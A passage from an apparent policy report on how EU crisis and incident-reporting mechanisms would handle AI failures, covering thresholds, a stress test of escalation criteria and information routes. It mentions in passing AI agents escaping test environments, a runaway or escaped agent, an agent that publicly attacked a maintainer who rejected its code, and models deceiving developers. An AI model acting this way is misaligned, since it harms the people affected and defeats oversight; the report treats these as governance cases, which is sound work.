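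| Interference in the European elections | No single date | Information sharing, 24 April 2024 | None |
| Hantavirus outbreak | 2026 | Information sharing, first half of 2026 | None |
| Ebola outbreak | 2026 | Monitoring, 1 June 2026 | None |

The Council's list dates the first Covid-19 activation to December 2019, under the Finnish presidency. This looks like a mistake, because the Croatian presidency's paper, written at the time, records that Croatia took the decision in January.

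The list also includes the earthquake in Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, for which the Swedish presidency went straight to full activation. It includes no new activations in 2025.

The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that the IPCR can start quickly when the facts are clear and governments agree on how serious the crisis is. The French presidency activated it three days after the invasion. A failing AI model would probably look more like the early weeks of Covid-19, when officials could see a problem but not how large it would become. In the Covid-19 case, the Council presidency waited 34 days before moving from information sharing to full activation, the last ten of them after cases had begun to rise sharply in Italy.

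A presidency may have good reasons to wait, so these intervals do not measure how fast the procedure can work. Before full activation, senior officials had already held a videoconference on 7 February 2020, health ministers had met on 13 February, and a committee of national health officials had met ten times. Even three days would be too slow in the electricity example if engineers restored the power the same evening. The IPCR could do more in an incident that lasted days, such as a spreading attack on hospitals or a search for an escaped agent.

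The two lower modes have been easier to start. In 2026 the Cypriot presidency activated information sharing for a hantavirus outbreak despite the low risk to the public (The Brussels Times, *EU crisis protocol activated for hantavirus outbreak despite low public risk*). Politis' *Cyprus Activates EU Crisis Mechanism to Monitor Hantavirus Outbreak* describes this mode as a way to exchange updates and find gaps without involving the highest political level. The presidency ended the activation on 3 July and left a monitoring page open.

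The presidency activated the IPCR for the 2024 elections about six weeks before the vote. This is a useful precedent for AI because the presidency acted on a risk without waiting for proof of damage.

Full activation can also last for years. The IPCR has been in full mode for the migration crisis since November 2015, and its activations for Ukraine and the Middle East were still open in October 2026. A presidency can use an open activation for related events. When the presidency called an emergency meeting on Iran in 2026, the Cypriot news agency CNA noted that the IPCR had been active since the start of the war in Gaza. If a government blamed Russia for an AI-assisted cyberattack, the presidency could perhaps discuss the attack under the Ukraine activation without a new decision.

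None of the listed activations was for a cyberattack or an AI system failure. The election case comes closest, since EU leaders had named AI-generated disinformation among the risks. The Council has used the IPCR in exercises on cyberattacks, but these cannot show whether a presidency would activate it for a real attack.

The IPCR could have been activated for earlier incidents, such as the September 2025 attack on the airport IT supplier Collins Aerospace, which affected at least seven major European airports, according to Bendiek and Hemmelskamp. Not activating it was not necessarily a mistake, because airlines and national authorities may not have needed ministers to get involved. But it does mean that the first large AI incident would test the procedure on a new kind of problem.

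### How well it works

The most favourable assessments come from the Council itself. In its 2018 decision, it called the IPCR "instrumental" in monitoring and supporting the response to the migration crisis. On 13 February 2020, it welcomed the "swift activation" of information sharing for Covid-19, which had started within four days of the first EU cases. The Council made this assessment eight days before the sharp rise in cases in Italy, so it is evidence of a prompt start but offers little evidence of how the IPCR performed under pressure.

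Independent evidence about the IPCR is harder to find. The Council itself must review the arrangements within 12 months of a deactivation, with input from the member states, the Commission and the High Representative. The 2018 decision does not require it to publish the result or consult outsiders. The restricted web platform also makes it hard for researchers to check whether the ISAA reports were accurate or timely.

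Hollander and van Loon, of the Dutch think tank Clingendael, are more critical of EU crisis management as a whole. They studied suspected sabotage in the Baltic Sea, the crisis on the border with Belarus and the energy crisis that followed the invasion of Ukraine, and found a "jumble" of institutions and agencies involved in cross-border responses. In the Baltic cases, unclear legal and operational responsibilities threatened to make the response less effective, and the unanimity required in foreign and security policy made it harder to decide quickly.

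Proposed reforms include clearer roles, faster exchange of information and a standing arrangement that links the Council, the Commission and the diplomatic service. The IPCR already connects these three institutions, but ISAA reporting begins only after activation. A standing arrangement could help especially with AI incidents, because officials could compare early signs before deciding whether they had a crisis. However, it would need staff, and governments would have to be willing to share sensitive information outside a crisis.

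Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also argued that the EU's decision-making has not kept pace with cyberattacks, sabotage and drone incursions. On 16 September 2026 she announced plans for an Emergency Security Protocol (Martin, 2026, *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*). A single member state could trigger it, and all 27 governments would then meet to coordinate a response. The protocol is modelled on Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members consult when one of them feels threatened.

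The protocol would give each government a right that it lacks under the IPCR, where it has to persuade the presidency or meet the demanding test of the solidarity clause. That could save time if the presidency did not see the danger or had other priorities. The protocol might not help with an accidental AI failure, because von der Leyen presented it as a response to security threats. In the first hours, a government might not know whether it was facing an accident or a security threat.

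## Civil protection and the physical consequences of an AI failure

An AI failure that cuts off electricity or closes hospital wards creates a need for supplies and staff, such as generators, fuel and nurses. Governments can ask one another for these through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM). The Union set it up in 2001, and countries often turn to it for fires, floods and earthquakes. In July 2026, France and Portugal activated it for the first major forest fires of the summer, according to Agence Europe (2026). Ten countries outside the Union, including Norway and Ukraine, also take part.

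### What counts as a disaster

*Decision No 1313/2013/EU on a Union Civil Protection Mechanism* (UCPM) (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2013) defines a disaster in much the same way as the solidarity clause, as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. But a government doesn't have to show that a crisis has clearly overwhelmed it to use the UCPM. Although the decision's recitals mention overwhelmed states, Article 15 lets any affected member state ask for help.

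As with the clause, the cause of a disaster makes little difference to whether the UCPM applies. The UCPM covers natural and man-made disasters, including "technological" ones, a term the decision does not define. The Council of the EU's *EU civil protection* (2026) also includes "human-induced disasters". The blackout in the electricity example could therefore qualify, as could a failure that left hospitals unable to treat patients.

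The UCPM is poorly suited to an AI failure with no physical effects. A runaway agent "may have" a severe impact, and a government that feared for its water supply could ask other states to station equipment nearby in advance. But a UCPM response deals with the immediate consequences of a disaster, so someone else would still have to handle the agent itself.

### How a request works

Suppose the blackout lasts into a third day in Portugal and hospitals are running out of fuel for their generators. A request for help would go through these steps:

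1. Portugal warns the Commission that a request is likely, so that the Commission can alert other governments.
2. It sends the request to the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), with as much detail as possible. For generators, this would include the number and the output.
3. The ERCC forwards the request to the other countries through the Common Emergency Communication and Information System (CECIS). The Commission also gathers verified information about the situation and recommends what to send.
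4. Each government decides promptly whether it can help and replies through CECIS with its terms and any costs.
5. Portugal directs the operation on its territory, but foreign teams stay under the command of their own governments.

The request lapses after 90 days unless Portugal gives new reasons for extending it.

The ERCC has staff on duty at all hours, so a request should get an answer at any time. Under Article 14, a state must notify "without delay" any other state that a disaster could affect, and also the Commission if the effects could be significant. The AI Act does not clearly require this kind of warning. However, the Article 14 duty does not apply where another EU law already covers notification, so in a power cut the warning might go to energy officials first and reach civil protection staff later.

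Governments can offer help case by case or send teams and equipment that they registered beforehand in the European Civil Protection Pool. If national resources and the Pool are not enough, help can also come from rescEU, a common reserve.

| Source of help | Who decides to send it | What the Union pays |
|---|---|---|
| Offer made for the occasion | The government making the offer | Up to 75 percent of transport costs |
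| European Civil Protection Pool | The government that registered the team or equipment | Up to 75 percent of operating costs, including transport |
| rescEU | The Commission, in close coordination with the requesting state and the state that holds the equipment | 75 percent of operating costs, or 100 percent for resources needed in unlikely disasters with a high impact |

The country that asked for help normally pays the rest. In an environmental disaster, the Union can cover all the transport costs, but the country must then seek compensation from the polluter and repay the Union. The decision contains no similar rule for a company whose AI model causes a blackout, so a government that wanted the company to pay would have to rely on other laws.

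A failure in many countries at once would test this system hardest. Governments can keep their Pool equipment at home, or recall it, if they have an emergency of their own. If the same model failed in ten countries, the states with spare generators might need them at home. rescEU is meant for such shortages, and the Commission decides which country gets help first when requests conflict. Until the end of 2027, though, part of the rescEU reserve may consist of national equipment that the Union helps to fund, and the state that supplied it still decides whether to send it.

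### How fast help arrives

The 2013 decision sets no deadline in hours for any of these steps. Under the Commission's more detailed 2014 rules, firefighting planes were to be ready to leave within 3 hours of a government accepting the offer, and high-capacity pumps within 12 hours. After the earthquake in Türkiye and Syria on 6 February 2023, rescue teams set off the same day.

The mechanism is probably fastest at earthquake rescue, because the teams train for it and the need is obvious. Large generators would take longer. Somebody has to find ones that suit the hospital's wiring, load them, drive them across Europe and connect them, which could easily take more than a day.

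The people involved have plenty of practice, as the Commission counted 66 activations of the Union Civil Protection Mechanism in 2023, more than one a week. The mechanism's budget for 2021 to 2027 is €1.263 billion, plus up to €2.056 billion from the Union's Covid-19 recovery fund.

### What the UCPM could and could not supply

The UCPM could supply much of what people need when a machine fails, but little of what engineers need to repair an AI model.

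| Need | Could the UCPM supply it? |
|---|---|
| Electricity for hospitals and waterworks | Yes, with generators from other states or rescEU |
| Care for patients | Yes, with emergency medical teams |
| Transport for equipment bought elsewhere | Yes, and a request can be for transport alone |
| Emergency communications | Partly, with equipment from other states; governments can also use the Union's satellite services |
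| Experts on disaster management | Yes |
| Experts who can find a fault in an AI model | Possibly, but the decision provides no dedicated team |
| Access to the model or its logs | No |
| An order to the model's provider | No |

Generators are a well-tested form of help, since the Commission has sent many of them to Ukraine from rescEU since 2022.

Article 17 lets the Commission include its own experts in a team it sends to a disaster, so an engineer from the AI Office could join. The team can also consult specialists remotely. This would probably work better, because someone examining a model needs access to the provider's systems and gains little from being at the disaster site.

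The Commission selects the team's regular members from experts that governments nominate, partly on the basis of their UCPM training and experience of earlier missions. Few AI specialists are likely to have either, so the Commission would have to look for them elsewhere during the emergency.

If hospitals came under a cyberattack, their government could ask the Cybersecurity Reserve for people to restore the computers and the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM) for medical teams to treat patients in the meantime. The Council of the European Union's Cyber Blueprint makes the Commission responsible for keeping UCPM requests consistent with the cyber response.

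Member states could also prepare for AI failures through the summaries of their main disaster risks, which they send the Commission every three years. The next one is due by 31 December 2026. For risks that could affect several countries, they must describe the preventive measures they consider most important. A government that included the failure of a widely used AI model would have to consider which hospitals and power companies depended on it. This would take little effort, and it would give the Commission a reason to include such a failure in the disaster scenarios it draws up with governments.

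### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout shows how quickly an infrastructure failure can cross a border. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds, and a small part of south-west France briefly lost power. Spain's government said the country lost 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60 percent of its demand at the time, in five seconds. Trains stopped, hospitals switched to generators and many mobile networks failed as their batteries ran down.

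AI did not cause the blackout. Experts working for ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity grid operators, described a chain reaction in which excessive voltage made power plants disconnect. Spain's official inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack.

Grid operators did the most urgent work themselves. They restarted hydroelectric plants, drew electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected the network region by region. Portugal's transmission grid was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m. EU law already required operators to have plans for restoring the grid after a blackout and to help their neighbours. The ENTSO-E investigation also took place under EU rules on major grid incidents.

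The general crisis mechanisms played a much smaller part. Neither Spain nor Portugal appears to have asked for help through the UCPM or from the Cybersecurity Reserve. The Council lists no new IPCR activation in 2025.

Spain was probably right not to ask for generators. If it had asked at two in the afternoon, other governments would have needed time to make offers, and a convoy leaving twelve hours later would still have been on the road when the power returned. The UCPM would matter more if a blackout lasted several days, or if damaged equipment left some regions without electricity after the rest had recovered.

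An AI fault could make a blackout last longer. Operators restoring power have to match supply to demand at every stage. If they relied on the same faulty forecasts that had caused the blackout, they could cause another. A quick warning from the model's provider or the software firm could help more than a delivery of generators, but the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM) has no procedure for getting such a warning from a company.

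### The Critical Infrastructure Blueprint

The Council adopted the Critical Infrastructure Blueprint in June 2024, after the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 made governments worry about attacks on shared infrastructure. Like the Cyber Blueprint, it is a non-binding recommendation. It describes how governments and EU bodies should share information, coordinate public messages and organise their response when a disruption of critical infrastructure affects several countries.

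The two blueprints differ mainly in the kind of failure they cover. The Critical Infrastructure Blueprint deals with non-cyber disruption, such as a cut cable or a damaged power station. If an incident affects both the physical infrastructure and its cybersecurity, the Council wants officials to apply the two blueprints consistently, and the Critical Infrastructure Blueprint has a section on such cases.

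A bad AI forecast does not clearly belong to either category. In the electricity example, the blackout is physical, which suggests using the Critical Infrastructure Blueprint, although nobody has damaged a power station. The fault is in software, so infrastructure officials might expect the cyber networks to take the lead. But members of those networks might object that the computers are working normally and nobody has attacked them.

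The Commission is the body most likely to resolve this. Under the Cyber Blueprint, it passes information between EU-CyCLONe and the contact points for the various crisis mechanisms, and it proposes ways to combine their responses. This gives it a good reason to convene both groups before anyone has determined what kind of incident it is. However, this role applies to large-scale cybersecurity incidents, so the Commission might have to act on its own initiative if the incident stemmed from a faulty forecast.

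### Finance and aviation

Some sectors have their own coordination arrangements. For finance, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, recommended the Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework (EU-SCICF) in December 2021. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets are responsible for building it, and the Council still described it as under development in June 2025.

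EU-SCICF is for major cross-border cyber incidents that threaten the financial system as a whole. An attack that shut down a payment network could qualify. It is less certain whether the framework would apply if a fraud detection model used by many banks began to block legitimate payments. Customers would be unable to pay for food or fuel, but the banks' systems would still be running and correctly applying the model's output. Supervisors might decide that the effect on the public mattered more than the technical cause, although the framework's focus on cyber incidents gives them some reason to hesitate.

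The Commission and Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flows across Europe, set up the European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell after ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010. The cell brings together governments, airlines, airports and air traffic control services to agree on how to keep flights moving.

The cell suits AI failures better than EU-SCICF does because it deals with disruption to flights, whatever the cause. If an AI scheduling tool failed at five airports, the cell's members could agree to limit arrivals and divert some flights before they knew what had gone wrong. Companies also take part in the cell, whereas the IPCR's web platform normally excludes them. The tool's supplier would still have to repair it.

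Other essential services have fewer crisis mechanisms of their own. The Cyber Blueprint's list of sectoral crisis mechanisms has "n/a" for rail, road, drinking water and waste water, although transport as a whole has a network of national contact points. If an AI system that controlled chemical dosing failed at waterworks in several countries, governments would have to rely on the general mechanisms.

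### The planned reform and the crisis hub

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the Union Civil Protection Mechanism* (2025) would replace the 2013 decision on the mechanism and bring civil protection and health emergencies under one law. It is part of the package for the Union's 2028–2034 budget. The Commission announced the revision in March 2025 in the Preparedness Union Strategy, a plan with 30 actions for dealing with new threats.

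The most relevant change for AI is a proposed Crisis Coordination Hub, which would build on the ERCC and cover crises that affect several sectors at once. The Union could also fund the response to such crises under certain conditions. A model failure that hit electricity, hospitals and railways on the same day would be one such crisis. If each sector reported its own problem to the hub, officials there might notice that three apparently separate problems had begun at the same hour.

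The Council of the EU's *Presidency progress report on the proposal for a Regulation* (2026) records governments' concerns about the hub's relationship with the ERCC, its overlap with existing crisis bodies and its collection of sensitive data. In response, the Cypriot presidency proposed calling it a "Cross-sectoral Crisis Support Hub", which suggests a more modest role, and giving member states and the Council a say in its tasks. The objection about overlap is reasonable, since the IPCR, ARGUS and EU-CyCLONe already do similar work, but a permanently staffed hub could still be useful between crises.

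On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 424 votes to 105, with 83 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises* (2026). Parliament wants €12.42 billion over seven years, compared with the Commission's €10.68 billion. The Council of the EU announced a partial negotiating position on 20 November in *MFF 2028-2034* (2026). The two institutions still have to agree on a text, and the money depends partly on talks about the whole EU budget. The 2013 decision therefore still applies in December 2026, and the hub does not yet exist.

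Neither the 2013 decision nor the presidency's account of the negotiations mentions AI. In the version that Europalov reproduces, the proposal's recitals cover risks and threats of any origin. The presidency similarly wanted the mechanism to deal with the consequences of all hazards during the Council negotiations. The new law would therefore cover an AI failure without specifically mentioning it.

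For most emergency aid this is enough, because a hospital without electricity needs the same generator whatever caused the blackout. Naming AI would matter more for planning. Under the proposal's definitions, which EU Monitor publishes, the ERCC would select and deploy teams of experts, but it can send an AI specialist at short notice only if one is already on the list.

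## Which AI incidents would meet the threshold of each mechanism

The cause of an emergency matters much more under the AI Act and for the cyber networks than for civil protection, so an AI incident can qualify for one mechanism but not another.

The table applies the four tests to five incidents. "Disputed" marks the cells where lawyers could reasonably disagree. The AI Act column covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, because no system will fall under the duty for high-risk systems until December 2027.

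| Incident | AI Act | EU-CyCLONe | IPCR | UCPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attack on hospitals in three states | Probably reportable, but disputed if the model worked as designed | Yes | Likely | Yes, if hospitals need outside help |
| Faulty model update with no attacker, causing a blackout in three states | Yes if someone dies or is badly hurt; disputed if engineers soon restore the power | Disputed | Possible | Yes, if the effects last |
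| Theft of a model's weights, no harm yet | Disputed | Not yet, but it could follow the case | Possible | Of no practical use |
| Millions of small psychological or manipulative harms | Disputed, except for severe individual cases | No | Possible | Of no practical use |
| Near miss found in testing | No, unless it belongs to a pattern behind a real incident | No | Very unlikely | No |

### How the tests apply

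The attack on hospitals most clearly meets the crisis bodies' thresholds. It becomes a large-scale cybersecurity incident once it has a significant impact in two member states. Its wide impact would also give the Council presidency good reason to activate the IPCR. A government could request medical teams because a threat to patients is a severe impact on people.

The AI Act is harder to apply here. A serious incident requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system. A model that writes working attack code for a criminal has not malfunctioned, but the word "incident" probably covers misuse. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems treats a system as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the system, and the guidance includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hacking is a foreseeable misuse of a model that can write code. A provider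 could argue that the gang would have broken in anyway with ordinary tools, but it would have to show that the same hospitals would have suffered the same damage.

Whether the faulty update is reportable under the AI Act depends on the harm it causes. The update itself counts as an incident or malfunction, because the draft lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples. It would be reportable if it caused a death. If it caused a blackout that engineers repaired the same evening, the answer would depend on how "irreversible" is interpreted. The IPCR and the UCPM have no such condition.

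The theft of a model's weights is a cybersecurity incident because it compromises the confidentiality of stored data. It is probably also a significant incident, since a potential financial loss is enough to qualify. But the theft alone is not yet a large-scale incident, which must exceed a member state's capacity to respond or have a significant impact on at least two member states. EU-CyCLONe could still follow the case, because the Council of the European Union's Cyber Blueprint also covers potential large-scale incidents.

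The theft has not led to any of the four harms in the AI Act. A lawyer might argue that it caused "serious harm to property", since a frontier model is very expensive to train. However, the draft guidance treats damage as serious when the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the provider still has its own copy of the model.

The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report the theft anyway. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the European Commission also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide authoritatively whether such breaches are serious incidents.

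Small psychological harms mostly fall below the AI Act's threshold for a serious incident because the definition refers to serious harm to "a person's health". A million users each becoming slightly more anxious would not qualify. The draft guidance includes psychological disease that stops someone from functioning day to day, so a case in which a chatbot encouraged one user's delusion until he needed hospital treatment could qualify.

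The incident might also qualify under the fundamental-rights category. The draft guidance reserves that category for large-scale interference, so the number of users would support this classification. Lawyers would then argue about which obligation the provider had breached. One candidate is the Act's ban on manipulative AI, but the ban also requires that the system cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group.

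EU-CyCLONe would have no role in a case like this, because the chatbot is available and its data are intact. The presidency could activate the IPCR on political grounds, as it did over interference in the 2024 European elections. The UCPM's definition of a disaster is broad enough to cover severe psychological effects, but other governments would have little aid to send.

A near miss during testing does not meet the AI Act's threshold because no harm has happened. If the model is unreleased, the provider could also argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Recital 115 supports the opposite reading because it mentions incidents during development. The Cyber Blueprint encourages CSIRTs to share near misses with each other, but they would first have to learn of the near miss.

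The IPCR has the most flexible test for incidents without visible harm. But the presidency has to know about them, and the law does not clearly require anyone to report stolen model weights, small harms or near misses.

### Does a malfunction count as a cybersecurity incident?

In EU cyber law, an incident is an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that depend on network and information systems. The event does not have to involve an attacker, but it is less clear whether a bad answer from an AI model would qualify.

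Suppose first that the faulty update makes the model stop answering. An online service has become unavailable to its customers, so this is an incident on any sensible reading. A 2024 Commission regulation under NIS2 classifies a complete outage of a cloud service for more than 30 minutes as a significant incident, even if no attack caused it.

NIS2's definition of an incident is harder to apply if the model keeps answering but the answers are wrong. The service is available, no secrets have leaked and the forecasts come from the model, so the only remaining criterion is "integrity", which NIS2 does not define. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines it as accuracy and completeness, and a forecast that is 15 percent wrong is not accurate. Many security specialists use the word more narrowly, to mean protection against improper changes. The provider approved this update, so under the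 narrower meaning the forecasts have kept their integrity.

Companies only have to report significant incidents, so even under the broad meaning they could ignore nearly all of the mistakes that language models make all the time. This weakens the main objection to the broad meaning, which is that a wrong answer about a train timetable should not be a cybersecurity incident. The broad meaning also fits the Cyber Blueprint's all-hazards approach better, because an electricity company has the same problem whether a hacker or a careless engineer spoiled its forecasts.

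The words "event" and "compromising" suggest a reasonable middle position, that the data or service must have been sound until something damaged it. An update that suddenly ruined the forecasts would count, but a model that had always forecast badly would not. A model that gradually became less accurate over a year would be a borderline case.

The European Commission's draft guidance partly supports the view that AI failures belong in the cyber system. It covers cases where an AI system's malfunction caused a severe disruption that an electricity company, for example, has reported under NIS2. This implies that a malfunction can lead to a reportable incident, but it does not settle whether the malfunction is itself a reportable incident.

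That difference affects when EU-CyCLONe could act. Once the power fails, telephone networks and servers stop working, and their loss of availability is a cybersecurity incident. EU-CyCLONe could therefore deal with the consequences of the blackout even if its members thought the forecast was outside their remit. In that case, though, it would have no incident to act on before the blackout, when a warning would do the most good, because only the forecast would have gone wrong.

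A sudden loss of accuracy probably counts as an incident under NIS2 if it disrupts, or could severely disrupt, an essential service. EU-CyCLONe can act on that reading without permission because it decides when to activate itself. The electricity company's lawyers have a harder task, because they must decide within 24 hours whether some wrong numbers require an early warning. A sentence in official NIS2 guidance could settle the question.

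The AI Act clearly covers the malfunction, but only if it leads to serious harm. If engineers noticed the bad forecasts and prevented a blackout, the incident could fail that test. It could also fail the NIS2 test, which accepts potential disruption but may not cover the malfunction.

### A stress test of escalation criteria

Legal wording can be tested on paper against real cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, did this with a framework of their own, which decides whether an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria:

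1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the rules, for example because it is military?
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, weights leaving the developer's systems, or a loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
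6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Has a near miss revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The researchers applied these questions to ten incidents and noted where each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

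| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; poisoning of AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert: share information or offer support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
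| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed AI's role; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn authorities about a violent user |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. It identified the deepfakes and the psychological harm only after the researchers grouped many small cases together. Even then, Gomez and colleagues found that neither was severe enough to escalate in any single category of harm, so both results relied heavily on judgement about the combined effect.

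They identified four design patterns in existing rules that cause authorities to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for harm.** A developer may see its weights leave but never learn what the thief does with them.
- **Assessing each incident alone.** At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and no single image shows the scale of the problem.
- **Thresholds that companies cannot test.** Before a developer can report a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", it has to work out which obligations those are and how a breach would appear in its data.
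- **Treating a continuing condition as an event.** Psychological harm from chatbots may have no clear beginning or end, so there is no single incident to report.

The third pattern matches complaints from industry. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism of the undefined and vague terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

The stress test was a desk exercise on ten incidents, too few to estimate how often any set of criteria would fail. The framework's designers also chose the incidents and judged the results, and they accept that other assessors might have decided differently. They didn't run the incidents through the AI Act's own procedure. Their criticisms of the Act come mainly from comparing its text, as it stood in April 2026, with what their framework caught.

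Their first criticism is also a little too strong. The voluntary Code of Practice's rule on stolen or escaped weights can be triggered without confirmed harm, but they name a Californian rule on models that deceive their developers as the only current trigger of this kind.

### Triggers before harm

International health law shows how an earlier trigger could work. Governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox or SARS, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues would treat a few AI incidents the same way if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single person or organization can see both the danger and its results.

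The theft of a model's weights could meet all three conditions, depending on what the model can do. The escape of an AI agent might also meet them. If there were a short list of such events, companies would not have to argue about whether harm had already occurred, and the AI Office could pass on a warning while harm could still be prevented.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) goes further and recommends compulsory reports on near misses, and on incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover the near miss in the table and help with what Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry", where AI developers see most of the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them.

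### Adding up small incidents

Financial regulators already have a method for small incidents with a shared cause. Under the rules that accompany DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, a bank must treat computer incidents as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident.

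One of those criteria is the number of clients affected, with a threshold of 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients. If the same payment fault affected 60,000 clients in February and 50,000 in May, the two failures would reach 100,000 only when counted together. Other thresholds include a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and a financial impact above €100,000. A bank can check these figures much more easily than an AI company can decide whether harm is "serious".

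Adding up minor incidents would suit repeated failures of one AI model. The model's provider is the obvious company to do this, because each customer sees only its own failures. A bank, a hospital and a railway might each have minor problems with the same update without knowing about the others' problems. Neither DORA's rule nor the Code would reveal a pattern across several AI providers, so the AI Office would have to compare the providers' reports.

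Adding up incidents works less well for psychological harm, which is hard to divide into separate cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that figure alone triggered a report, the threshold would always be met. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. For example, a rise from 0.07 to 0.10 percent within a month might be worth investigating.

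Companies do not yet measure these harms the same way. OpenAI counts users with possible signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied conversations that could leave users "disempowered". Regulators would need common definitions and continuous data before they could set a limit. Even then, a higher rate might only reflect better detection by a company, or more people in distress turning to chatbots for help.

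### The case against lower thresholds

Lower thresholds would produce more false alarms. Testers deliberately provoke models into forbidden behaviour, so a rule that made every attempted escape reportable could generate a huge number of reports about tests that had worked as intended. In its draft guidance, the European Commission similarly defends a narrow reading on fundamental rights, arguing that authorities would otherwise receive reports that required no action.

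The AI Office would struggle with the workload. If ten providers each reported 200 near misses a year and an official spent one day on each report, the work would take about nine full-time staff, in a safety unit of just over 40. An urgent report about stolen model weights could wait in the same queue as reports of failed tests.

Compulsory reporting of every worrying test result can also give providers a reason to run fewer tests or describe the results more mildly. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This could help, but only if companies trust it.

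False alarms are a bigger problem for crisis bodies than for regulators. A false alarm can lead a hospital to disconnect a diagnostic system that works, and ministers who are repeatedly called to unnecessary emergency meetings may be slower to attend the next one.

High thresholds also have a drawback, because they can exclude worrying incidents. California's law has a clear numerical test for catastrophic harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident from 2027. Fischer and Presta found that none of the recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments had clearly met this threshold.

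The objections are stronger against lower thresholds for crisis activation than against earlier reports to the AI Office, which can read a report without alarming anyone. Not all reports need to be compulsory or immediate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. A provider could report minor near misses in a monthly summary and call the Office the same day if someone stole its model weights.

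## How information could pass from AI regulators to crisis bodies

An early report to the AI Office helps a hospital or a grid operator only if someone passes the warning on. Neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Blueprint requires the AI Office or a market surveillance authority to send an incident report to EU-CyCLONe, the IPCR or the ERCC. They do not forbid it either, so an official who wanted to warn one of these bodies usually could.

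The table shows the possible routes. "Allowed" means the sender has a recognised channel but no duty to use it. "No rule" means the law does not address the step.

| Route | Crisis body it could reach | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office to the Commission's representative in EU-CyCLONe | EU-CyCLONe | Allowed; the non-binding Cyber Blueprint encourages it |
| AI Office to other Commission departments through ARGUS | ERCC, and the IPCR through ISAA reports | Allowed |
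| AI Office to the staff who write ISAA reports | IPCR | Allowed once the IPCR is active |
| AI Office directly to the ERCC | ERCC | No rule |
| Market surveillance authority to the Commission | Any of the three, through the routes above | Required for high-risk systems, but with no cases before December 2027; no rule on the next step |
| Market surveillance authority to the national CSIRT or cyber crisis authority | EU-CyCLONe | No rule in the AI Act; NIS2 asks for cooperation between regulators in general terms |
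| Market surveillance authority to the national crisis centre or civil protection authority | IPCR, ERCC | No rule |
| Affected organisation to its CSIRT under NIS2 | EU-CyCLONe | Report required; sharing it within the networks encouraged |
| Software manufacturer to a CSIRT and ENISA under the Cyber Resilience Act | EU-CyCLONe | Report required; informing EU-CyCLONe is one of ENISA's tasks |
| AI provider directly to a crisis body | Any of the three | No rule |

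The two routes under cybersecurity law are the most dependable today, but neither passes through an AI regulator. A hospital that reports an intrusion to its CSIRT may not know that the attackers used an AI model, or which one. The company that does know must report to the AI Office, but the AI Office is not required to pass the information on.

### The Commission as the link

The Commission has a part in every mechanism in the table. It houses the AI Office, sits in EU-CyCLONe, runs the ERCC and ARGUS, and co-writes the ISAA reports.

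Under the Council of the European Union's Cyber Blueprint, the Commission should also help information flow between EU-CyCLONe and the contact points for the crisis mechanisms in Annex II when a large-scale cybersecurity incident affects several sectors.

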